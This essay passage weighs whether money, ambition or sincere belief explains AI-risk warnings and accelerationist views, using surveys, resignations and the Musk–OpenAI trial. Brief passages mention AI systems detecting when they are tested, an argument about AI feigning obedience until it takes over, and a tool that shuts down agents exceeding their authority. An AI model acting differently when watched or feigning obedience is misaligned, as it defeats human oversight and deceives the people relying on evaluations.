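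Alexander supports the first reason mainly with surveys by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. He reports that 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences took part in the 2024 round, and that most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

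In the larger 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues, and asked different people different versions of the question about extinction (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the version that Alexander quotes, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. When a journal published the survey, Grace and her colleagues wrote that, depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of participants gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

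Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that critics of the 2023 survey objected to how it framed its questions and to its links with effective altruism. The complaint about framing is fair, since the share of worried researchers varied by 13 percentage points with the wording. But even the lowest figure, 38%, is far too high to fit the idea that only people with something to sell are afraid. The complaint about effective altruism is another motive explanation. It concerns the organisers, whose sympathies might have influenced how they wrote the questions, rather than the thousands of AI researchers who answered them.

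The survey also weakens the argument that warnings about extinction distract from present harms, because researchers as a group worried about both. More than half of the participants in 2023 thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

But Alexander goes too far when he says that outsiders are "just as" concerned. Showing that would require comparing the answers of company employees with those of academics, and his figures combine everyone's answers. They support the weaker claim that a great many people outside the companies think the danger is serious, which is enough to refute the idea that the companies invented it. A newer survey also supports this claim. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound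 alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Many of these researchers would presumably lose grants or jobs if governments took their advice.

Some of Alexander's examples are stronger than others. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, both began campaigning about the dangers of AI in 2023. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but he has just told readers that Hinton quit his job at Google. Hinton left a company before he spoke freely, which is useful evidence of a different kind. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, is the better example of an outsider. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also has a great deal of money at stake in AI and is also calm. Both cases count against the view that a large stake in AI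 makes people sound the alarm.

The evidence about timing is stronger, at least for Dario Amodei. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a conversation in October 2013 in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others discussed the risk from superintelligent AI. This was before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Amodei was not working in the technology industry. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how a coalition of AI companies might avert a "catastrophic" race and eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and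 win.

The presentation was for colleagues, so it was not meant to impress investors. It also outlined the policy Amodei proposed in September 2026, limits that the leading companies would share. Anthropic did not exist at the time of the presentation, so he did not devise the policy to protect it.

But an early and sincere belief does not rule out later incentives. Amodei now runs a company whose interests could affect the details of his proposals, such as which models the limits would cover and who would check them. His early warnings are also not evidence about the motives of other executives, who may have started warning about AI only when it benefited them.

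Money may explain Anthropic's reasons for continuing to develop advanced AI better than it explains the company's warnings. In 2022 Amodei said that the company should keep close to the most advanced AI to study its dangers, but should not race ahead or build excitement about giant models. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. It had also revised its safety policy, and critics complained that it had dropped what many of them had understood as a commitment to pause development if the risks became too great. The company answered that if it held back alone, less responsible competitors would take the lead. That may be true, but Anthropic also has a large financial incentive to believe it. Alexander notes that AI companies' warnings have recently become more dire. Hype could explain this, but so could honest alarm at how fast AI is improving. Growing alarm is a poorer explanation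 for Anthropic's weaker promises of restraint.

Alexander's third reason, that the plot would be stupid, is the least conclusive, because companies do adopt foolish strategies, and a risky one can look clever to the people who chose it. Warning that your product may exterminate humanity is still a strange way to sell software, and a government that believed the warning might close the company. The argument therefore makes a plot less likely, but the probability is not negligible. It also does not refute Ng's modest claim that "a few" entrepreneurs have used fear to attract investors, which could be true even if the danger is real.

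### Choosing whom to fund

Donors can distort a debate even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose 1,000 researchers have studied the risks of AI, and 100 of them think the danger is great. Donors who fear AI offer full-time jobs to 50 of the 100, and nobody pays the other 900 to write reassuring articles. Every paid expert the public hears will now give a warning, although nine in ten researchers disagree. The 50 have not changed their minds and believe what they say, but the number of experts the public hears giving warnings mostly reflects the donors' choices.

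The tobacco industry may have used the same method when it looked for scientists who already doubted the danger of passive smoking. Showing that a speaker is sincere, or held his view before anyone paid him, does not refute this kind of explanation, because both are part of it. The remedy is to survey people the donors did not choose, as Grace largely does.

The next table compares answers from people with different reasons for taking part. The summit survey covers 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, who answered in February 2026. The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* and shows what a Harvard University audience thought before the event.

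| Group | Median probability of extinction or lasting disempowerment | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People at a summit on existential risk, 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | 40–60% | 50.5% |

People who work on the danger are much more worried than AI researchers in general, as the salary argument would predict. But the Harvard audience was even more worried, and most of its members presumably had no such salary to protect. The simplest explanation is that frightened people are more likely to attend an event about the danger or take a job working on it. The questions differed slightly and AI improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, so the exact gaps mean little. But the comparison does show that a well-paid group can be unusually worried without the pay having caused it.

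Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made an early argument about incentives of this kind in a 2019 essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*. She argued that forecasts of human-level AI in the near future attract money and attention, while people who expect a long wait have less to offer a funder, so outsiders hear too much from those who think it is near. Alexander, one of her critics, objected to the word "scam" for what might be honest but biased reasoning, and thought that people on each side of such disputes tend to feel that the other side is silencing them.

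Taylor was right that the incentives existed, and her point about selection is still a good reason to look for unpaid opinions. But it was a poor guide to how fast AI would improve. AI has since advanced faster than most cautious forecasters expected, as Todd's comparison of forecasts with results showed. A reader who had dismissed the short-timeline forecasts entirely because of who was paying for them would have been badly prepared for 2026.

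### Anthropic's shares

In 2026 some effective altruists began to worry that money would make warnings about AI milder. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees also donate to charities that work on AI safety. A $6 billion tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees, would turn some of this wealth into money they can give, and a public share offering could release far more. Anthropic was still preparing its public offering in September 2026, when David Karpf wrote about the company's incentives.

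Some of the charities that might receive money from donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic evaluate the company's models or recommend laws that would bind it. Critics fear that these donors will favour technical research and voluntary safety tests over campaigns to stop AI development. Nobody would have to give an order, because charities that need the money would learn which projects get funded, and those that called for Anthropic to shut down would stay small.

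One objection is that people are entitled to fund what they believe in. The critics compare such funding to a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates its drugs. They say this is a problem even when the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because the institute may depend too much on the company's money to say that a drug doesn't work. The drug studies described earlier support some caution, although sponsorship had a modest effect in them.

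One critic made predictions that would help settle the matter. If the fear is justified, money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety charities within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on advanced AI should grow more slowly than the rest. The critic will admit to having been wrong if more than half of the funding comes from outside the industry and the charities' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic. Government institutes and older foundations have begun to pay for AI safety work, which makes the better outcome possible.

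The prediction about growth is hard to interpret, since donors might refuse to fund a campaign because they think it would fail. It would be more telling if a charity softened its recommendations after accepting the money, with no new evidence to explain the change. This applies the test of whether a view varies with the stake to an organisation.

Ng thought that money encourages people to exaggerate the danger of AI, whereas these critics worry that money from an AI company will encourage them to understate it, or at least to recommend gentler remedies. Both could be right about different donors. Anyone who explains a safety group's opinions by its funding therefore has to find out who funds it, because being paid to work on AI safety could bias the group in either direction.

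### The same distrust, different conclusions

Fight for the Future is a digital rights group that campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and war. In a statement of 14 September 2026, *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*, its director, Evan Greer, says of AI executives that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say". She still wants people to believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous. She calls on Congress to pass strict rules that hold companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevent future harm, without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies. She wants lawmakers to take their advice from independent experts, civil society and the communities most affected.

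Taken literally, Greer's position is inconsistent. If nothing the executives say can be trusted, their warnings are no reason to think that AI is dangerous. But she has other reasons to think so. Her group already had its own evidence of harm from surveillance and warfare, and Grace's surveys show that many researchers outside the companies fear something worse. The danger the executives warn of can therefore be likely even if their warnings are weak evidence for it.

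David Sacks, the White House adviser, also thinks that AI companies raise fears for their own benefit, and he concludes that states should not regulate AI the way they have been. Lennard starts from a similar distrust and wants attention to return to data centres and weapons. Greer wants strict regulation written by someone other than the companies. All three could agree about the executives' motives, so their disagreement must have another source. Sacks thinks that state laws hurt startups and help China, while Greer thinks that unregulated AI threatens human rights "if not humanity itself". Those are claims about laws and about AI, and executives' financial motives are not evidence for either.

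## What giving up money shows

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, shortly before he would have owned shares in the company, and many people found his warning more convincing for that reason. How much more convincing it should have been depends on how much he gave up by resigning, and on whether people were judging his sincerity or the truth of his warning.

### Costly signals and statements against interest

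The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea of a costly signal (an act too burdensome for someone who does not mean what he says) in 1973 for job applicants. In his simplest model, a degree teaches nothing useful, but employers still pay graduates more because studying is harder for less able people and only the able find it worth the trouble. A costly act therefore works as a signal only if it is less worthwhile for people who are pretending than for people who are sincere.

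Suppose that resigning costs a researcher an amount *c*. If he is sincere, he gets something worth *s* to him, such as no longer helping to build a thing he fears. If he is only after attention, he gets something worth *i*. The resignation tells the two kinds of people apart when

*i* < *c* < *s*.

A critic can challenge this evidence of sincerity by arguing that the sacrifice (*c*) was small or that an insincere person stood to gain a lot (*i*). If fame is worth more than the shares, a fraud would give up the shares too.

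American courts use a similar idea for statements. They normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a lawyer offers as proof of what it says. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for a statement against interest if the speaker cannot testify. The statement must have been so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it "only if the person believed it to be true". The speaker can still be mistaken, for example by admitting to a debt he wrongly believes he owes.

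In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court decided that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a statement that damage the speaker. If a suspect says that he carried the drugs but that they belonged to his boss, admitting he carried them hurts him, but naming his boss as the owner may help him. Outside court, too, one damaging admission does not make everything around it reliable.

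### Coxon's shares

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after four months there. He says employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told the news site Axios, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Mills adds that researchers who had left Google over safety did so after years of work and presumably kept their shares. NDTV likewise observes, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, that most people who raise an alarm about their employer wait until their money is safe.

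It is hard to say how much Coxon gave up, because nobody published the value of his grant. NDTV called it a "potentially significant payoff", and other commentators spoke of millions. A researcher who spent eight months at OpenAI came away with $700,000 of its equity, according to Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*. At that rate six months would be worth about $525,000, though Coxon's terms may have been quite different. Companies also tend to hand over shares in instalments, and anyone who leaves loses the later ones, so leaving in September instead of November cost him only the first.

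Even the four months are in dispute. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, says his time at Anthropic was reportedly about six weeks, or a few months at most. If it was six weeks, he would have had to stay another four and a half months to get any shares, so leaving without them is less remarkable.

He also kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had spent most of the previous three years. This made the loss easier to bear, and it means the claim that he did not have "anything to gain" holds for Anthropic's valuation but not for the industry's. Still, his warning did not serve that stake in any obvious way. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives, and that Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with him, promised a bill to pause AI development.

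Coxon gained attention. He had a Wikipedia article by the next day and was soon giving interviews. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) describes this as going from obscurity to fame overnight. But how much a sacrifice signals depends on what the person could expect to gain when making it. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) counts 169 million views of his posts within five days, 28 times as many as when Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, resigned in 2024. Going by that precedent, Coxon could have hoped for about six million views, which is still a lot of attention and something some people would pay for.

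### What critics inferred

Tenbarge's subtitle refers to a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Profit is a weak explanation of Coxon's own conduct, since he left before he could share in Anthropic's profits. Other people might profit from his warning, but that would not show why he gave it.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, says in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was worried about AI before he worked for either company. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at a London college for people who want to change politics through technology. In 2022 he reportedly received a scholarship from a major funder of effective altruism, though Goertzel calls the exact amount "online gossip". Goertzel concludes that Coxon joined the AI companies to change them from inside and deliberately timed his departure.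 Coxon has said that he now hopes to tell the public what the next few years will look like.

If this history is right, it supports Coxon's sincerity, because he held the view before he had a salary, shares or an audience. Goertzel grants that the fear "seems heartfelt", which is some evidence of sincerity because the concession does not help his case. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* points out that the *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive on the resignation the day Coxon published his statement. This planning proves little, because a man who believed that everyone might die would want a large audience as much as a man who wanted to be famous.

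Goertzel's better point is about what Coxon learned at work. Many people thought that Coxon, a programmer, became frightened because of something he saw inside the companies. If he was already frightened when he arrived, his fear is much weaker evidence that anything there was frightening.

### Meaning it and being right

The odds method keeps these conclusions separate. (The numbers are again invented.) Suppose a listener starts with even odds that Coxon means what he says. She thinks a frightened researcher would leave before his shares vested with probability 0.1. She thinks a publicity seeker would do so with probability 0.01, because he could have had both the publicity and the shares by waiting two months. The likelihood ratio is 10, so her probability that Coxon is sincere rises from 50% to 91%. If she thinks a clever publicity seeker might give up the shares to look more credible,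 she could raise 0.01 to 0.05, which would reduce the ratio to 2 and her probability that he is sincere to 67%.

Whether AI is dangerous is a different calculation. Imagine that the leading companies employ 5,000 researchers, and that each has a chance of 1 in 1,000 of resigning in sincere alarm in a given year if the danger is small, and 3 in 1,000 if it is great. Had the listener picked one researcher in advance and watched him resign, the ratio would be 3, and her probability of great danger would go from 10% to 25%. But nobody picked Coxon in advance. The public heard of him because he resigned, and with 5,000 researchers somebody almost certainly would:

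- if the danger is small, the chance of at least one such resignation is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%
- if the danger is great, it is 1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰⁰, or almost exactly 100%

The ratio is about 1.007, which raises her estimate from 10% to 10.1%. She would learn far more from counting resignations. Under the same assumptions, she should expect about five sincere resignations a year if the danger is small and 15 if it is great, although friends who persuade each other to leave should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

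Private information can change how much giving up money shows. Suppose a researcher resigns and reports that a secret test went badly, a result with probability 0.5 if the danger is great and 0.05 if it is small. A listener who believes him should multiply her odds that the danger is great by 10, which raises her probability from 10% to 53%. His sacrifice matters because it gives her a reason to believe the report.

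Coxon offered little of this kind. He told Axios that AI systems know when someone is testing them, calling this "just a daily fact" of the work, but AI companies had already published similar observations. According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Coxon did know what his colleagues say in private, and paddo reports that those who answered him in public called his account "broadly accurate". This is good evidence that people at the companies are afraid, but it is evidence of danger only to the extent that their fear responds to the facts.

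He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." By the reasoning in *Williamson*, this admission deserves more trust than the accusations because it weakened his case. His lost shares are not evidence that Anthropic had already cut corners, because he did not claim that it had.

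### Kokotajlo and Hinton

Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger known risk. He left OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused. The *New York Times* put his equity at about $1.7 million, and he said it was at least 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, so he kept his.

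Keeping the money does not weaken the signal, because he had good reason to expect to lose it when he refused. His signal was also clearer than Coxon's. Someone who merely wanted to leave could have signed, and someone who wanted attention could not be sure of getting any. The refusal shows most directly that he valued being free to criticise OpenAI very highly. He also revealed that the company had been pressing people to keep quiet, so the silence of other former employees was no longer a sign that they were content.

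Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, and became well known for them. Coxon names the project as an inspiration, according to Goertzel. Each resignation that leads to an interesting new career makes the next one less of a sacrifice, so later resignations are weaker evidence of sincerity, even if the people who resign are just as sincere.

Geoffrey Hinton gave up the least money. He was 75 when he left Google in May 2023 after ten years there, and he said he was ready to retire anyway. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. His sacrifice was to publicly question his own work and predictions. He had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and he said that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He also dropped his earlier view that AI smarter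 than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Few people enjoy saying such things about their own careers, so his willingness to say them is good evidence that he meant them.

| Person | Money at risk | Money lost | What he added besides his opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, 2026 | Anthropic shares of unknown value | All of it | What colleagues say in private |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | About $1.7 million of OpenAI equity | None | OpenAI's pressure on leavers to keep quiet |
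| Hinton, 2023 | Little | Little | An expert's change of mind |

Of the three warnings, Hinton's is probably the best evidence of danger, even though he lost the least by giving it, because his knowledge of the subject matters more than the size of anyone's sacrifice.

### What an accelerationist could give up

Someone who believes that AI will cure diseases and make everyone richer has no reason to sell his shares in AI companies. A sincere accelerationist would keep them and so would a cynical one, so keeping them doesn't help us tell which he is. Selling might even suggest that he had lost faith. People who hold the doom view can show that they mean it by leaving a company they think is dangerous, but an accelerationist can act on his beliefs and serve his own interests at the same time, so it would be unfair to conclude that he is less sincere because he has never made such a sacrifice.

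Real cases are hard to find. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised a total of $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. But Brockman has a large stake in OpenAI and might spend that much simply to protect his shares. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, passes on a report that he withdrew his support after an intense backlash. This suggests that the promise had caused him more trouble than he expected, and is little evidence of whether he believes in rapid progress. David Sacks sold some of his technology investments when he joined the White House, but ethics rules put pressure on officials to do that whatever they believe.

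The founders of the automation company Mechanize angered some of their former colleagues in AI forecasting by starting it. Their willingness to lose friends over the company is some evidence that they believe in its work. But they may also become extremely rich, so someone who didn't believe in the work might have made the same choice.

A convincing signal would have to cost an accelerationist money without slowing AI down. An investor with a large holding in a company that keeps its models secret could campaign for open models that anyone can download, and lose money as they spread. An executive who says that AI is safe could promise to pay personally for any disaster his products cause. If he thinks the chance of disaster is zero, he would expect to pay nothing, whereas someone who privately thinks it is 10% would expect to pay a lot. The promise would not work for human extinction, since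 nobody would be left to collect, but it would work for smaller disasters.

### The people who stay

Stanciuc reports that Evan Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon, stayed at Anthropic even though he said the company has no plan yet. A frightened researcher may stay because he hopes to make AI safer from inside or thinks a less careful person would replace him. He may also like his salary. Staying is compatible with all of these motives, so it is weak evidence for any of them. If 2% of frightened researchers and 1% of the others leave in a year, then 98% and 99% stay, and the likelihood ratio for staying is 98/99.

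People who resign are also an unusual sample. They may be more frightened than their colleagues, less patient, or better able to live without the salary. Someone who relies mainly on resignation letters to learn what AI researchers think will overestimate how frightened researchers are.

People can also give up money without leaving, as Anthropic's co-founders have promised to do with 80% of theirs. The company has also pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If the founders keep their promise, a desire for personal luxury explains their actions less well. But they would still be very rich with the remaining fifth, and the pledge costs them nothing until they pay it. They also still have an interest in the share price, because a founder who plans to spend his shares on causes he cares about has good reason to want them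 to be worth more.

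## Equity, ambition and thrill as explanations of acceleration

Critics who attribute accelerationists' views to greed or thrill tend to leave out the reasons accelerationists give for wanting speed. The British magazine Prospect summarised the main one in early 2024, which is that faster science will save lives, so people alive today owe it to later generations to hurry. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, decided that the West needed another AI effort after he saw the Chinese company Baidu recruiting engineers near Google's headquarters, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘He wanted to be CEO’*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compares AI to cars, which became safer as they advanced. He wants governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave theoretical harm alone, according to Hong (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*.

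Anyone can examine these reasons without knowing what Khosla or Huang owns. Khosla's argument depends on what China would do if the West slowed down. Huang's comparison with cars works for dangers that cause a series of small accidents, because engineers learn something from each crash, though cars also became safer because governments required seat belts. The comparison does not work if the first accident kills everyone.

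### The equity argument

Critics who point to accelerationists' shares are usually making an argument like this:

1. An accelerationist owns shares in AI companies.
2. Strict rules or widespread fear would make those shares worth less.
3. People find it easy to believe what protects their wealth.
4. So he would probably call for speed whether or not AI was dangerous, and his reassurance is weak evidence that it is safe.

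This argument mirrors the one about salaries at AI safety charities and has the same limit. Even if all four steps are right, they give no reason to think that AI is dangerous. But the sums are often much larger, since an investor may lose billions by changing her mind, compared with a salary for a charity employee.

Greed could lead an investor to favor acceleration even though, as accelerationists can answer, an AI catastrophe would kill him too and leave him unable to enjoy his wealth. One investor has very little effect on whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his campaign against regulation adds $100 million to his fortune and raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so by their standard, avoiding the added risk to his own life is worth about $13. A selfish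 man would accept that risk for the money without deceiving himself. The same risk to eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but almost all of that harm would fall on others.

### Huang, Andreessen, LeCun and Sacks

Nvidia has a large financial stake in AI. In the three months to 26 July 2026, data centres brought in $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue, or more than 92% (NVIDIA, 2026). If a limit on AI development cut those sales by a quarter, the company would lose about $22 billion in revenue every three months.

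A pause in AI development would hurt Nvidia, but fear of AI could lead to more monitoring, which would help it. Hong points out that protecting computers against rogue AI agents also takes chips. In late September Nvidia released a safety platform, part of which runs on the company's own processors and can shut down an agent that exceeds its authority. Huang's advice to keep moving fast and make AI safe through engineering would sell many chips, but an engineer who was sincerely confident about AI might give the same advice.

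The four tests do not settle whether Huang's equity explains his calm about AI. He has run Nvidia since 1993, and for most of that time it mainly sold graphics chips for video games. His remarks about AI from those years would show whether he was calm about it before Nvidia depended on it. The equity argument fits Huang better than it fits executives in general, because a company that sells chips to all the AI companies would lose from almost any slowdown, while the AI companies themselves might profit from rules that shut out their competitors. He has not obviously acted against his interest. He told CBS that AI companies must not compromise safety, but he gave up nothing by saying so.

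Timing is little help in judging Marc Andreessen's motives, because he co-founded the browser company Netscape in 1994 and has owned technology shares for nearly all his adult life. The political spending of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, is also weak evidence, since people also spend money on causes they believe in. It would be more revealing if the firm supported a policy that hurt its investments or opposed one that helped them. Its campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is not a clear example. The bill's main duties applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it spared most startups, and the firm presents itself as their champion. But the firm had also invested in some of the companies that could afford to train such models, and it argued that startups would suffer if large companies stopped releasing the open models that startups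 build on.

Other investors in AI disagree with Andreessen. Reid Hoffman, whose firm owns part of Anthropic, sided with the company against Sacks. We may therefore learn more about an investor's views from which AI shares he owns than from the fact that he owns some.

Equity does not explain Yann LeCun's views well. His $3 billion company cannot be the original reason he is calm about AI, because he left Meta to start it only at the end of 2025. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which animals got from evolution. He was working for Facebook by then, so a critic could blame that salary instead. But for years LeCun said that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, were a dead end, while his employer spent billions on them. His opinion about extinction also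 stayed the same when he changed jobs. His new company is developing an alternative to language models, so he now gains when investors share his low opinion of them, but he held that opinion before he started the company.

David Sacks had to reduce his financial stake in AI when he joined the White House, and he continued to support rapid progress. This is a weak test of whether money explains his views, because he kept so many investments. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he still had at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that there was a conflict of interest, and he had obtained ethics waivers. American law generally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances unless they have a waiver, however sincere they are. That is sensible, because an official's decisions can raise the value of his own shares, and people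 should be able to object without knowing his motives.

### When the view comes before the shares

If shareholders are more optimistic about AI than other people, their optimism may have led them to buy the shares rather than resulted from owning them. Statisticians call this reverse causation.

Imagine 1,000 engineers, of whom 400 expect AI to go well and 600 are worried. Half of the optimists and a tenth of the worried engineers go to work for AI companies, which pay them partly in shares:

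| | Optimistic | Worried | Share who are optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers with AI shares | 200 | 60 | 77% |
| Engineers without | 200 | 540 | 27% |

None of the 1,000 engineers has changed their mind, but a critic who saw only the last column might conclude that holding shares nearly triples optimism.

Khosla's investment in OpenAI may be a real example. He put in $50 million when the company was worth $1 billion, twice his largest first investment in 40 years. He says he sent his own backers a letter of apology because he realised how foolhardy it looked. If so, he had formed his opinion of OpenAI before he had any shares to protect. The letter itself would be better evidence than his account, which he gave years later, when he held a hugely valuable stake and a trial that threatened the company was about to begin.

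Owning shares may still strengthen an opinion that someone already held. Nvidia's long-serving employees could help separate the effect of the shares from that of earlier opinions. Many of them joined to design chips for games, and their shares became AI shares without any decision on their part. If they are calmer about AI than similar engineers at chip companies that missed the boom, the shares are a likely reason.

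Buying shares also shows less about a person's beliefs than it seems to. An investor who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone can sensibly buy AI shares. If everyone dies, he will not need the money, so he only has to consider the other 80% when he invests. His purchase shows that he expects AI to make money if people survive.

### Sceptics with little to gain

The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues counts against explaining optimism by shares, as well as against explaining fear by salaries. The equity argument would be much stronger if shareholders were the only people calm about AI, but many of the participants were academics, and half of those who answered the main question about extinction gave it a chance of 5% or less. More than a third of those asked about speed wanted AI to progress faster than it was then, though the newer survey of researchers suggests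 that support for speed has since fallen.

Some sceptics of AI catastrophe have held their view for years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky's fears since 2008, when they debated them on their shared blog. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued that AI will take decades to change the economy and that people will have time to adapt. They do not call for faster development, and they have a small stake in the debate because they wrote a book debunking claims about AI.

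Jeremy Howard, an open-source developer who teaches AI through free online courses, argued in July 2023 that licensing powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. He published this argument before he co-founded an AI company that December, but strict rules on open models would have restricted his work even when he had no shares to lose.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, disagreed with the doom view in a March 2023 comment under Scott Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. He joined OpenAI only later, so his job there cannot be the source of his view. He argued that there was no reason to expect a very intelligent AI to pursue a single goal obsessively, and that AI systems made too many mistakes to feign perfect obedience until they took over. The second argument is weaker now, because it relied on the limitations of 2023 systems, and today's are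 far more capable and often detect when they are being tested. Barak had no OpenAI job to protect when he made it, so the absence of a motive does little to guarantee that an argument is sound.

### Brockman's journal

Ambition is usually harder to document than shares, because few people write down that they want to be rich or to beat a rival. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in his journal in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Local News Matters dates the entry to August and Lichtenberg to September.) OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and its founders were discussing whether to set up a company that could attract investors. Under one proposal, which they abandoned, Brockman would have owned 11%. That stake would have been worth $1 billion if the company had reached a value of about $9 billion.

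The journal became public because Elon Musk, another founder, sued OpenAI, Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, for betraying its charitable mission. On 4 May 2026 Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, as Newsday (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the stake to suggest that greed had driven Brockman. According to The Information, Musk's side contrasted the stake with OpenAI's founding documents, under which the organization was "not organized for the private gain of any person". Brockman explained that $1 billion would have made all the effort worthwhile. Molo asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman conceded that he had not. He insisted that pay was "secondary to the mission" and that, when he received his stake in 2018, nothing suggested OpenAI would ever succeed financially,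 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026).

A private journal is good evidence of what someone wants, because the writer is not trying to impress investors or voters. Brockman's journal also fits former adviser Page Hedley's account of Brockman's questions about money and winning, reported in the *New Yorker* in April 2026. But the public has seen only the passages that two sets of lawyers picked out. OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and published longer extracts. Those come from November 2017, so they provide no context for the question about $1 billion.

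The November entries are more mixed than either side's summary. Brockman hoped that raising the money would show Musk that "we can outperform him even at something he's great at". On the same day, he worried about being honest and wrote that turning the nonprofit into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

Ambition explains OpenAI's change of structure, and perhaps its speed, better than it explains anyone's opinion about the danger of AI. According to notes of a call that September, Ilya Sutskever, another founder, described the mission as minimising existential risk by building friendly AI. So at least some of OpenAI's founders took the danger seriously and still wanted to build the technology. The wish for wealth that one founder recorded in his journal does not show that he thought AI was safe, let alone that AI is safe.

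OpenAI made the same kind of accusation about Musk, saying that he demanded full control of the new company and wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. Its lawyers also tried to introduce a message from Musk telling Brockman that he and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America", arguing that it showed Musk was out to attack a competitor. The judge excluded it because the lawyers should have raised it while Musk was testifying. Musk had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which counts against the accusation.

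The trial did not settle any of this, because the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, as reported in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The most useful testimony about motives may have come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who appeared as an expert for Musk. He said that the first company to build AI as capable as people might control much of the world's economy, so companies are tempted to put safety second. When a lawyer asked whether this would apply to Musk too, Russell said yes, if Tesla was building such AI. His argument applies to generous executives as well as greedy ones, because each fears that somebody else will build it first.

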